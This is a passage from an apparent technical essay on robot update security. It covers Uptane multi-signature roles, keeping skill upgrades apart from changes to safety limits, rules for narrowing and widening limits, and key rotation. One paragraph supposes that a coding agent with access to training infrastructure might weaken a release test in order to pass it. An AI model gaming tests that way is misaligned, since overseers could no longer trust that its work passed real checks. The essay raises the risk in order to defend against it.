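| Installer and version counter | Platform engineers | Signing the files to install |

A maker could do part of this with Uptane, which can already require several roles to sign the same file. The arm would then accept a new skill only if both the developers and the test team had signed it. Suppose each team's key has a 1% chance of being stolen in a year. If the thefts are independent, the chance of losing both is 0.01%. If both keys are on the same build server, one break-in can take both, and the chance rises to nearly 1%.

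In the update software of Qin and colleagues, a skill upgrade can't change the policy files. Adding a skill or editing the robot's persona requires a different request, and only the operator may edit the persona. This separation would stop a faulty upgrade from altering the policies. It helps against an attacker only if the requests need different credentials, since otherwise the attacker could make all of them with one stolen login.

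Separating permission to send updates from permission to change the limits becomes more important as software takes over the engineers' work. Luo and colleagues describe Eureka, which rewrites the code that scores a robot's attempts, and ENPIRE, in which coding agents modify the training infrastructure after experiments on real robots. Such an agent needs permission to change how the robot learns, but it shouldn't be allowed to change the release tests, because it might weaken a test to pass it, as Zhou and colleagues warned.

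Separating the power to send updates from the power to change limits slows repairs. At a small company with only three engineers, a repair that needs signatures from two teams may have to wait until Monday. One way to reduce the delay is to let one person narrow a limit in an emergency but require two to widen it. Anyone on duty could then lower the arm's speed cap at once. A drone needs an exception because a speed cap of zero could make it fall, so even a change that looks cautious has to stay within a range that engineers tested beforehand.

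Guards need updates too, for instance to correct the braking rate when loads get heavier. The correction should come as a separate update, signed by the safety engineers and tested with the skill already in service. If the maker sends the new guard and a new skill together, a failed test doesn't show which one caused the failure.

The owner and the maker both have reasons to loosen the limits. A warehouse manager behind schedule might raise the arm's speed cap, and the maker might raise it remotely to improve its sales figures. Requiring both signatures to widen a limit would prevent either from doing so alone, which would protect the other party and the workers near the arm.

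Somebody must also be able to replace the keys. In Uptane, the Root role does this, and it can require signatures from several keys. A new list of keys is valid only with enough signatures from the old list and enough from the new one. If three of five keys must sign, a thief with two can't appoint new keyholders. But if the maker loses three, its machines will reject every new list it sends.
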